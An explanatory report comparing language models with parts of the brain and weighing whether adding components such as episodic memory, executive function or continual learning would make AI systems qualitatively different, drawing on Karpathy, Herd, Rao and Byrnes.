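# Would adding brain-like components make AI systems qualitatively different from today's language models?

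## The question, and the parts of brains and language models it concerns

Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. The AI systems that companies build around them write software and solve graduate-level mathematics problems, but the networks themselves normally retain nothing from the previous day's work. Some researchers explain such gaps by saying that a language model resembles one part of a brain. On their account, a system that also had counterparts of the other parts might differ from today's models in kind, not only in degree. Whether they are right depends on facts about brains and language models, and on what "different in kind" means.

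Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compared language models with the brain part by part in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He likened the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to a piece of cortical tissue, because it learns patterns in text, sound or video much as the cortex can adapt to a new kind of input. He matched step-by-step reasoning to the prefrontal cortex and training by reward to the basal ganglia. He saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus and none to the amygdala, and he suspected that engineers could do without a cerebellum. He was not sure that anyone should build an analogue of a brain, and he used the list mainly to describe what the models lacked.

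Others match language models to the brain differently. Sam (2024), in *How LLMs are and are not like the brain*, compares the transformer to the association cortices, large regions that encode how things relate to one another. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, holds that it works most like the hippocampus. If so, engineers already have the part that Karpathy could not find. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, list missing functions rather than missing brain parts: actions tied closely to prediction, a hierarchy of parts and wholes, and memory for events. Any list of what is missing depends on how the model is matched to the brain, and that is not settled.

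Language models also differ physically from brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the complexity of a single biological neuron. Studies of brain alignment do find that a model's internal activity can help predict recorded brain activity. This report instead compares what brain parts do with what AI systems can or cannot do.

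### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96). In each layer an operation known as attention lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every token, compares the current token's query with all the available keys, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

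attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. Another set of connections then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Sejnowski's *Are brains and AI converging?* likens this loop to the circuit between the cortex and the basal ganglia, which also produces sequences one step at a time.

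The network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable; formally, they reduce the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge, but it has so far been trained only to continue text.

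Reinforcement learning comes later and changes the same weights using a different signal. The model produces outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward comes from either human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct. Karpathy gives the example of a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times. If three attempts succeed, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields one bit of feedback. Although the method is crude, it can reward results that no human example demonstrates.

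After release, the weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, points out that a user who praises an answer does not alter them. The context, which is the text the network can currently process, does change. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes it as adaptation "without any parameter updates". Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

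Patel roughly estimated how much storage a model uses per token in its weights and in its context. Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. In use, it holds about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than useful information, but they fit the common experience that a model answers questions about a chapter far better when the chapter is in its context.

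Fixed weights are partly a choice. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives the practical reason, which is that safety reviews, benchmark reports and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, so an operator who changes them loses the certification. Exceptions exist in research. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a preprint by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by having it repair a damaged version of itself, which is different from learning a new job during months of use.

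### What surrounds the model in 2026

Few people now use a text predictor on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and other software. Many models also generate intermediate text before they answer, called a reasoning trace, in which they break a problem into steps, try alternatives and correct themselves. Each step is added to the context, so the model can use it in the next.

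In an agent, the software around the model, called the harness, gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. This lets the model search the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. The harness can also store notes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory systems that persist across sessions, libraries of skills that agents write for later use, and working rules that agents revise after feedback. Such agents are becoming more powerful and more common, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

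Some claims about what language models lack depend on whether they concern a model alone or an agent. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Sejnowski writes that language models have "no self-generative activity that outlasts the dialog". That is true of a model alone, which computes only when software runs it, but much less clear for an agent that a timer starts every morning and that reads its notes and continues its work. Rao and colleagues accept that agents act through tools but call what they do pseudo-actions, because one network both predicts the world and chooses what to do, with no separate controller.

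### The brain parts and their jobs

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It processes the senses, supports language and planning, and learns gradually from experience. Its front region, the prefrontal cortex, keeps goals and information in mind and helps to organise sequences of thought. Researchers have long disputed whether the whole cortex uses a single learning procedure. When Patel asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, he answered that "we don't know". Rao and colleagues call the cortex's architecture surprisingly uniform. Seol stresses the differences between areas, noting that the fourth of the six cell layers is dense in the primary visual area, while the fifth and sixth are thick in an area that detects motion. These descriptions can both be accurate, since areas may share a plan but vary its proportions. Nobody has shown how far the variation changes the computation.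 Sejnowski cites evidence from the cognitive neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko that the areas for language are distinct from those for reasoning.

The hippocampus, deep inside the brain near the ears, stores new memories quickly, in sets of neurons that overlap relatively little, so that a new memory does not overwrite old ones. It is the part of the brain most closely tied to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which a person stores after one exposure and recalls later. Neuroscientists still disagree about how long a memory depends on the hippocampus and whether its basic function is memory, mapping space or predicting sequences.

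The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons below the cortex that help to select actions. Cells in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine, which signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and the basal ganglia use this signal to learn which actions lead to reward. Sejnowski thinks that evolution reused these circuits for words and thoughts. Karpathy doubts this and thinks people use reinforcement learning for motor skills such as throwing a ball, and hardly at all for problem-solving. Learning from dopamine continues throughout life, whereas developers usually finish a model's reward training before they release it. Sam describes a reinforcement learning module that evaluates each word as the model writes, but ordinary language models don't run such a module during use.

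The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, predicts the consequences of movements before they happen, which allows fast correction. Sejnowski extends this to cognitive consequences, and Karpathy is sceptical here too. The thalamus passes most sensory signals to the cortex and carries signals between cortical areas. Many researchers now think it also controls which signals get through, though textbooks long treated it as a relay.

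The amygdala marks events as significant, especially threats, though its old reputation as the brain's fear centre is probably too narrow. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The brainstem maintains breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness, and it contains many of the cells that send dopamine and similar chemicals through the brain. *How to evolve a brain* (2022) groups the amygdala, hypothalamus and hippocampus under "mid-brain", but anatomically all three belong to the forebrain. The hypothalamus and brainstem are central to what Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, calls the steering subsystem, the innate parts that supply drives and rewards. One point in dispute is how much of human intelligence, as opposed to motivation, depends on them.

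### Three meanings of "simulate"

Simulating the hippocampus could mean any of three projects, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

The most literal project copies neurons and their connections. For memory, this means a digital model of hippocampal cells whose connections strengthen and weaken as they do in an animal. Neuroscience News' *AI Brain Model Shows How Neurons Learn, and Where They Fail* reports on a related small-scale model of circuits in the cortex, brainstem and striatum (the input region of the basal ganglia). Without training on animal data, the model learned to sort images with about the same accuracy and variability as laboratory animals.

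A wiring map alone may not be enough to make such a copy, and it certainly does not explain how the original works. Seol recounts an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,510 transistors and a completely known circuit. They disabled transistors one by one and found some whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running. Those transistors did generic work that this game happened to need. They never identified the chip's real functional units with these methods. The simulated chip still ran the games, so the experiment shows a limit on what researchers can infer from wiring more than on what they can copy. Brains are also harder to copy than chips. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but a diagram does not give the strength of each connection or how it changes.

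A second project copies an algorithm from the brain without copying its cells. On the usual account of memory, the brain has a fast store that keeps events separate and a slow learner that extracts what they have in common, and it transfers memories from the first to the second, partly during sleep. Engineers can implement this procedure in ordinary software. Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, adds paired "hippocampal" memory banks to a small transformer, along with modules named after the thalamus, the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum. *HERD* (2026) has a similar division of labour without the brain anatomy. Its harness learns fast, its weights learn slowly, and after every stage the system moves what the harness has gathered into the weights. Karpathy had already said that language models lack this kind of overnight transfer.

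The loosest project reproduces the function of a brain part without copying its mechanism. For example, an agent might record in a file that a customer moved house on Tuesday, along with the new address, and search the file for that address a week later. By the definition above, this is a sort of episodic memory because the agent can recall an event after one exposure, although nothing in the mechanism resembles a hippocampus. It is only a partial functional equivalent, because the file contains only what the agent selected to record. A brain-like component can belong to any of the three projects, since it is brain-like if engineers add it to do a job that a part of the brain does.

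### Three tests of a qualitative difference

"Qualitatively different" can mean almost anything unless someone says in advance what would count.

The threshold test is whether AI systems go from almost never completing a kind of task to completing it reliably. The result depends heavily on what success rate counts as reliable. In evaluations that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, the best agents completed half of the software tasks that lasted just over two hours, but they reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems have since done better. Passing the test does not show that a new part was the cause, because steady improvement can also produce this change. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 95% of steps right succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, while one that gets 99.9% right succeeds in about nine in ten.

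The slope test asks whether performance improves with computing power at a different rate. A simple scaling law has the form E = aC⁻ᵇ, where E is the error that training can still remove, C is the computing power, and a and b are fitted numbers. A component that lowers a might save a factor of ten in computing power at every size. That would be worth a great deal of money, but a developer without the component could catch up by spending ten times more. A component that raises b is another matter. With b at 0.05, halving the error takes about a million times more computing power; with b at 0.10, it takes about a thousand times more, and the advantage keeps growing with scale. (The values are only illustrative.)

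The learning test is whether the system learns in a way that it could not before. The main candidate is continual learning, in which a system learns lastingly from new experience during use without losing what it learned before. Hou and colleagues give the classical version, in which a model learns a series of tasks and must keep its total error across them low without free access to the earlier data. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which changes that help with a new task damage the weights that supported old ones. A model must be plastic enough to learn and stable enough to remember, but increasing either plasticity or stability tends to reduce the other.

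Researchers disagree on whether continual learning must happen in the weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines it as updating weights from deployment, then considers the argument that this may prove unnecessary if six months of work experience can fit into a context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it as increasing competence over time and includes methods that leave the weights alone. The broader definition is better here because it leaves open whether keeping notes can be enough. It still requires the improvement to persist, as Hou and colleagues also do. Extra reasoning may improve one answer, but it doesn't count as learning if the system is the same afterwards.

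A single impressive benchmark score meets none of these tests. It may reflect questions that were already in the training data, or a range of tasks too narrow to represent the kind of work in question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both among the reasons test results often overstate practical usefulness. One score also can't show the slope of improvement as computing power increases, and if the whole benchmark fits into one session, the score doesn't measure what the system will retain a week later. Better evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers run the same system with and without the added part, on fresh tasks and at several levels of computing power, and test later what it has retained.

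## The view that a language model is one part of a brain and the rest can be added

People who expect engineers to complete a language model with the missing parts of a brain seldom set out the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it has four premises:

1. A language model does roughly the job of the cortex, or of the areas of the cortex that handle language.
2. Human ability also depends on other parts of the brain, or on functions that language models lack.
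3. Engineers can supply those parts, or functional equivalents of them, and connect them to a language model.
4. The combination would do things that no part does alone, so ability could rise sharply once the parts are in place.

Only the fourth premise implies a sharp change. Someone could accept the first three and still expect each addition to bring a gradual gain. Seth Herd, who modelled brain function with neural networks for about 23 years and now works on AI safety, comes closest to defending all four. Karpathy accepts the first three with reservations but expects slow progress. Rao and colleagues defend the second and third. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, holds a narrow form of the first three. He would treat language models as models of language use and connect them to models of how people think and learn before and apart from language.

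### Which part a language model resembles

To support his comparison with the cortex, Karpathy told Patel about experiments in which researchers rewired an animal's visual and auditory cortex and the animal still learned. The experiments concern one area of cortex doing another's work, so they leave open whether cortex could do the work of a hippocampus. If it could, a transformer might also learn the missing functions through training alone, and nobody would need to build them.

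Rao and colleagues see a likeness between language models and the brain in that both learn to predict. They work with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own input. In the version that Rao and Dana Ballard proposed, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors. The brain uses these errors immediately to correct its estimate of what is happening, and more slowly to adjust the connections that produced the predictions. Language models also learn by reducing prediction errors, but Rao and colleagues point out that they handle past input differently. A transformer keeps a long stretch of past input available and searches it by attention, while the brain uses recurrent connections to carry the past forward.

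Herd instead puts the language model in place of the central component of ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought. ACT-R has separate modules for memory, perception and action, and the central component selects the next mental step. ACT-R's designers associate that component with the basal ganglia. Herd describes the replacement in his essay *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, written when GPT-4 was new.

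One proponent compares the model to the cortex and another compares it to the basal ganglia. The argument can still hold, because premises 2 to 4 require only that a language model does some of the brain's jobs and not others. But the disagreement affects what an engineer would build next, because a model that already selects the next thought has less need for a separate part to do so.

### What the model lacks

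Herd's main candidate for addition is episodic memory. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares a language model without it to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who has plenty of knowledge and skill but can learn nothing new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry has common errors and odd cases, which an ordinary clerk learns within weeks, helped by an occasional hint such as to check that two fields aren't reversed. The amnesiac's supervisor would have to write ever longer instructions instead. Developers of agents do much the same, and Herd reports that they find it maddening.

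Rao and colleagues consider the lack of action the most serious gap in language models. They cite recordings from mice in which almost every area of the cortex, including areas that textbooks call sensory, responded to a movement the animal was about to make. A decoder could detect the coming movement from most of the recorded regions 25 milliseconds before it began. Motor regions send the rest of the brain a copy of each command, called an efference copy, which other regions use to predict the sensory input that will follow. A language model has no such loop. Rao and colleagues conclude that its understanding of softness is superficial, because it can write that an avocado is soft but has never pressed one.

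The avocado example may show that language models lack a kind of data more than a kind of part, because an ordinary transformer connected to a robot's hand could also learn from touch. They object to that arrangement for a separate reason, which concerns how the parts should fit together.

The clearest statement of premise 2 came in an online reply to Steven Byrnes. Byrnes believes that the cortex runs a learning procedure far more powerful than anything in a language model, so adding other brain parts would not supply the most important thing that is missing. The commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, argued that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same type of thing. Both build a large predictive model of the world, though the cortex may do it more efficiently. The large differences between people and language models would then come from the areas below the cortex,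 which have no equivalent in a language model. The commenter concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability, would probably be a language model with some extra parts attached and would not need a new approach. The commenter admitted that years of work on the basal ganglia might have produced a bias towards that part of the brain.

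Both sides of that exchange think that today's models lack something important. They disagree about whether what is missing belongs to the part of the brain that the models already resemble. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* pairs Byrnes's steering subsystem with a part that learns from experience, and a language model could fall short of either.

### How engineers could supply the parts

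Rao and colleagues propose the more thorough redesign. It comes from a theory they call active predictive coding, in which every area of the cortex computes two functions. One predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. The other, the policy, chooses an action suited to the present state and the task:

next state = f(state, action)

action = π(state)

A system can plan by combining the policy and the predictor. The policy proposes an action, the predictor predicts the resulting state, and the policy chooses its next action from that predicted state. The system can repeat this cycle many times without acting in the world.

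Their proposed system stacks several such pairs of networks, and the more abstract levels modulate the ones below. Each predictor could be a transformer. The policy networks would choose external actions, such as using a tool, and internal ones, such as querying a memory or taking one more step in a simulation. A copy of each choice would go back to the predictor, like an efference copy in the brain.

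Rao and colleagues object that training the predicting network itself by reward stops it from being a faithful model of its data. Most developers would reply that this is intentional, because they want a useful assistant and don't need a faithful sample of the internet. A better argument for keeping the predictor separate from the policy is that, in earlier work on active predictive coding, doing so made the predictor easier to reuse on new tasks. However, that work dealt with problems such as dividing objects into parts and finding a route, which are much narrower than what language models do.

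The paper also lists faults that the new parts might fix, including confident falsehoods and failures at simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Such faults are weak evidence that a part is missing, because a later model of the same design may not have them. Rao and colleagues promise AI that is safer, easier to interpret, more human-like and more energy-efficient. They do not predict a sudden jump in ability, so their proposal supports premise 3 but not premise 4.

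Herd's version adds only a harness to an existing model, and his first example was AutoGPT, an early agent program. A user gives AutoGPT a goal, and the program prompts the model to divide it into smaller ones. The program carries out an action for the first of these, then prompts the model to judge whether the action succeeded. Depending on the answer, it tries again or moves on. It also saves text from earlier steps, searches that text for passages close in meaning to the current problem, and pastes them into the context.

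Psychologists call this self-direction executive function and associate it with the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. Herd observes that the user supplies it in an ordinary chat by having the goal, judging the answer and deciding whether to ask again. AutoGPT did this poorly. It repeated itself and wandered off the task, which reminded Herd of patients with damage to those two regions. Agents in 2026 have better versions of the same loop and the same notes. That makes premise 3 easier to accept than when he wrote, and the doubt is now about how well the added parts work.

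Karpathy also suggested how engineers might supply the overnight transfer of memories that he found missing. A language model would review what had happened, generate practice examples from it and train on them, perhaps adjusting only a small set of extra weights for each user. Patel asked whether this might emerge without special design if developers rewarded a model for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy was unconvinced, because a model with an empty context always restarts from the same point. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* identifies the same gap. Current systems have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context, but no pathway from the context to the weights.

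### Why the parts might strengthen one another

*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* states that cognitive capacities "interact synergistically in human cognition," and Herd supports premise 4 mostly with examples. In one, executive function improves memory by choosing what to look for. Suppose an agent tries to order a hairbrush online and fails. Searching its memory for "hairbrush" might return nothing useful, but if the agent first works out which step went wrong, it can search for that step. If the payment failed, the search would return earlier orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find the product, the search would return occasions when a hairbrush went by another name.

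Memory in turn helps executive function. It lets an agent retrieve methods that worked before and keep a record of which tools failed on which problems. The agent can also plan in large chunks and recall the details of each chunk when carrying it out. Because the agent can fetch old results when it needs them, the context holds less irrelevant text, which Herd thinks helps the model use the rest.

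By 2025, after two years of agent development, several kinds of memory system existed. Herd compared managing the context to working memory, searching stored text to episodic memory, and further training to the slow learning of facts and skills. Yet in the projects he knew of, people decided what the agents should learn. He concluded that agents were not competent enough to direct their own memory. If the parts depend on one another, a good memory achieves little in an agent that judges poorly what to remember. Herd still allowed for "nonlinear progress from cognitive synergies (or “unblockings”)".

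Synergy means that one part makes another work better. It differs from unblocking, in which the other parts already worked and the system failed because the last one was missing.

An example from Karpathy's own career seems to be a case of the second kind. At OpenAI, years before the current agents, he worked on a program that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse and learned from reward. It pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, which works much better. Karpathy thinks the earlier program failed because it lacked the representations that a language model acquires in pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed alone but became useful when combined with a language model, as premise 4 requires. Computing power and data also grew enormously in those years,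 so the combination doesn't explain all of the improvement. In this case, the language model was the missing part, added after the reinforcement learning that corresponds to the "basal ganglia".

### A toy model of a missing part

Simple arithmetic shows when an unblocking would look sudden. Suppose that a task needs language, planning and memory, that a failure in any of them ruins it, and that the three fail independently. If they succeed at rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole task succeeds at the rate

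P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose language and planning each work 90% of the time and memory works 2% of the time. The system then completes the task in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.6% of attempts. Making language and planning perfect would raise that only to 2%, so a developer who kept improving them might conclude that the system could not do the task. Raising memory alone to 90% increases the success rate to 73%, so the system usually completes a task it almost always failed before.

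If memory improves in steps, the same formula gives a different picture.

| Success rate of memory | Success rate of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 73% |

Success on the task rises in exact proportion to the success of the weakest function, with no threshold. It jumps only if memory goes from 2% to 90% with nothing in between, which requires that the new part works well as soon as it is added and that no partial substitute came before it. If searching a file of notes already works 40% of the time, the system starts at 32%, and a proper memory slightly more than doubles its success. That would be a large improvement, but much smaller than the 45-fold gain in the first case.

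Much therefore depends on how good the substitutes already are. On planning, Herd once wrote that a language model must decide in a single pass through its network and cannot stop to think, as a person would before a rickety bridge. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then learned some of the skill of stopping to think. In 2025 Herd judged that they had mastered it only in areas where answers could be checked during training.

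Memory, too, seems to be partly present already. In comments on Herd's 2025 essay, a user named Raphael Roche recalled that ChatGPT had seemed more intelligent as its file of notes about him filled up. Another user, writing as Gwern, saw no large benefit from a newer version, which appeared to fetch passages from a few past conversations. These are two people's impressions, not measurements, but both describe a system with some memory.

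The toy model also shows how a real jump could go unnoticed. Suppose that only a quarter of the tasks in a test need memory and the rest need just language and planning. When memory goes from 2% to 90%, the average score rises from 61% to 79%. That would look like a year of good progress to someone who saw only the average, but like something close to a new kind of machine to an employer whose tasks all needed memory.

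More than one part may be missing. If the task also needs a fourth function, such as the ability to learn from reward during use, and that function succeeds only 2% of the time, as memory does, the whole task succeeds about three times in ten thousand attempts. Repairing memory alone raises this to 1.5%, which still looks like failure, and repairing the fourth function as well raises it to 66%. A disappointing experiment with one added part would not refute the view, because the benefit might appear only when the last part is added. But the view's holders could use this to excuse every failure unless they say beforehand which parts are needed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* openly includes such a condition, saying that AGI may be closer than people expect if learning in the weights can scale and "no other major obstacle emerges".

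The calculation so far multiplies the parts' success rates and assumes that no part improves another. In Herd's synergy, the parts also improve each other. Suppose that a good memory also raises the success rates of language and planning from 90% to 95%. The task then succeeds 81% of the time instead of 73%, and a job made of ten such tasks in a row succeeds 12% of the time instead of 4%. Synergy of this size matters most for long jobs, where Herd also expects memory to help most, since people use it to keep track of which parts of a large job they have finished.

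### Why Karpathy expects a decade

Karpathy thinks parts are missing but doesn't expect a sudden change. He told Patel that competent agents would take about a decade. He called the problems tractable but difficult, and acknowledged that his estimate was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

He offered one piece of evidence about how AI progresses. He had rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then updated it with methods from the following 33 years. The newer algorithms halved its error, but further gains required ten times as much data and much longer training. From this and similar experience, he concludes that algorithms, data, hardware and software have contributed about equally, and that all must keep improving together. In the toy model, he expects every rate to rise gradually, and none to jump from 2% to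 90%.

The digit network is a poor test of premise 4, though. It could already read digits, so it had no function near zero for a new part to repair. OpenAI's early web agent is closer to the disputed case. The part it lacked, a language model, did make a large difference, although language models took years to become good enough to do so.

According to the summary of Herd's research, adding episodic memory and executive function to language models can make them into "a “real” artificial general intelligence" that would soon outsmart people. In the earlier essay, though, he thought these additions alone were unlikely to turn the models of the time into an AI that could endanger humanity. He also thought it quite possible that unforeseen difficulties would slow the approach and that larger models would overtake it before the added parts worked well.

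## The view that human-like ability needs a different way of learning

Steven Byrnes rejects the first premise of that argument, that a language model does roughly the job of the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that somebody will discover a different learning method, which he calls brain-like AGI. He expects it to go from obscurity to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's in almost every field, within about two years. He counts reward training, tools and harnesses as part of language models, so a better harness would not meet his objection.

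Adam Marblestone, who worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, suspects that AI researchers have neglected the signals that train a brain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants machines to learn by predicting what happens in the world rather than predicting text. Both think something is wrong with how today's models learn, but they would replace different parts of the process.

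### The cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes judges AI by whether it can carry out large projects unaided. His usual example is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. People do this without outside help, while the AI systems he knew in 2025 needed people to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

Byrnes attributes human ability mainly to the cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections. The same brain design later produced farming, science and rockets, although it hadn't evolved for any of them. Dozens of theories try to explain what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He concludes that there is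 a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. On his account, AI companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

An AI with this core would need no special development for each new job. People operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control improve within hours, using the learning ability they already have. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn robotics or industrial design in the same way, when it needs to.

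The brain proves that some algorithm can do all this. The evidence that the algorithm is simple is weaker. Byrnes points out that its design must fit in the genome and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. But the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is enough room for an extremely complicated program.

Neuroscientists also dispute whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, lists the modeller Randall O'Reilly among the supporters of this idea, and Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among its opponents. If the opponents are right, evolution built much of the cortex's knowledge into it, and engineers would have more to discover than one learning rule.

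### How little work and computing power he expects

Byrnes guesses that the new method would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, counting from when it first does something that looks impressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters, describes millions of person-years of work over the same range. The sharp change Byrnes describes doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the transition.

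Byrnes argues that imitation gives a language model useful abilities early but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. With a system that learns without copying people, most of the hard work would come before the system became useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, but little more to get it far beyond that. Developers could then give a brain-like system more neurons, run it faster or copy it. People who expect more gradual progress reply that weaker versions would appear first and be combined with language models.

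He also guesses that human-level AGI could run, and even train, on roughly one gaming graphics card. Elsewhere in the essay he estimates that it would take 1,000 times less computation than language models trained in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². He adds in a footnote that researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, which are data-centre chips, and he expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

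These guesses agree only roughly. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would need 23 days. A gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed would need about six years. If Byrnes's "many months" on one card means eight months, the saving would have to be closer to 10,000-fold. He does not defend the estimate in the essay but refers readers to an earlier analysis. He correctly points out that different architectures have different scaling curves, but that does not establish how large this saving would be.

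His estimate of when AGI will arrive is the loosest of all: probably 5 to 25 years, followed by "who knows".

### Whether someone would have found it already

One objection is that a much better method would be worth a fortune, so someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where so much money is at stake, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes's main answer, though, is that the cortex already runs a working learning algorithm that nobody can yet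 write down.

That is a good answer to the claim that no such method exists. But the suitcase is a weaker example because few people were looking for a better one, whereas Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. The chain reaction is a closer match. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and fission in 1938, and they had a working reactor by 1942. If AI depends on a comparable discovery, rapid progress could follow a long delay.

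But we should also expect a long search if the cortex relies on many separate tricks that researchers must find one at a time. In that case, the delay would be evidence against a sharp change. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand the broad outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the rest quickly. That is possible, but the same literature has so far supported dozens of incompatible theories. His reply shows that a better method could have stayed hidden, but it doesn't settle whether that method would arrive all at once.

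### Why he thinks language models will fall short

The forecast depends on the premise that language models will not reach superintelligence first. Byrnes states this flatly in *Foom & Doom 1* and says he won't argue for it there. He comes closest to arguing for it in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), but he warns readers not to take that essay as proof that language models cannot scale to superintelligence.

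The essay starts from a thought experiment. A deep Q network, a type of program that learns from game scores, plays the Atari game *Breakout* a million times and improves as it goes. A transformer is trained to predict its moves. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue as the deep Q network would. The deep Q network improves by changing its weights repeatedly, each change building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity alone. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few such updates, but he thinks millions are out of reach, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it.

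Byrnes applies this to people too. A language model may imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, but Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the process by which Joe would spend years building a field that nobody has written about.

In the comments, Byrnes proposes a test of the wider claim. A developer would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not then solve hard problems that the books leave out. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, but for each new token the model has only as many successive steps as it has layers, and it starts each time with the same weights. A student with the same books would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read.

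One commenter objected that the model can write notes. A note carries a conclusion from the last layer back to the first, so the number of steps has no fixed limit, and reward training might teach the model to write explanations that its early layers can use immediately. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that notes merely make the textbook longer. It is still unclear how much understanding a model can recover from a good note in one pass, though larger or better-trained models might recover more. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

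Another commenter said that someone using the same reasoning ten years earlier might have concluded that a transformer could not do eight hours of expert programming. Byrnes replied that a system that has read billions of lines of code can do such work by recombining what it knows, without further learning. He may be right, but this makes his view harder to test, because he can describe almost any success as recombination.

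The argument is strongest against a frozen model that has only imitated people. It does not rule out a language model with a program that keeps retraining it on new experience. Byrnes allows that such a system might exist, but says its continual learning would come from the retraining program, not from imitation. People who want to add missing parts to language models could accept that. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers continual learning less difficult than it seems. Byrnes thinks people who discuss continual learning in this way often mean keeping track of information, which is a narrower problem than building new knowledge.

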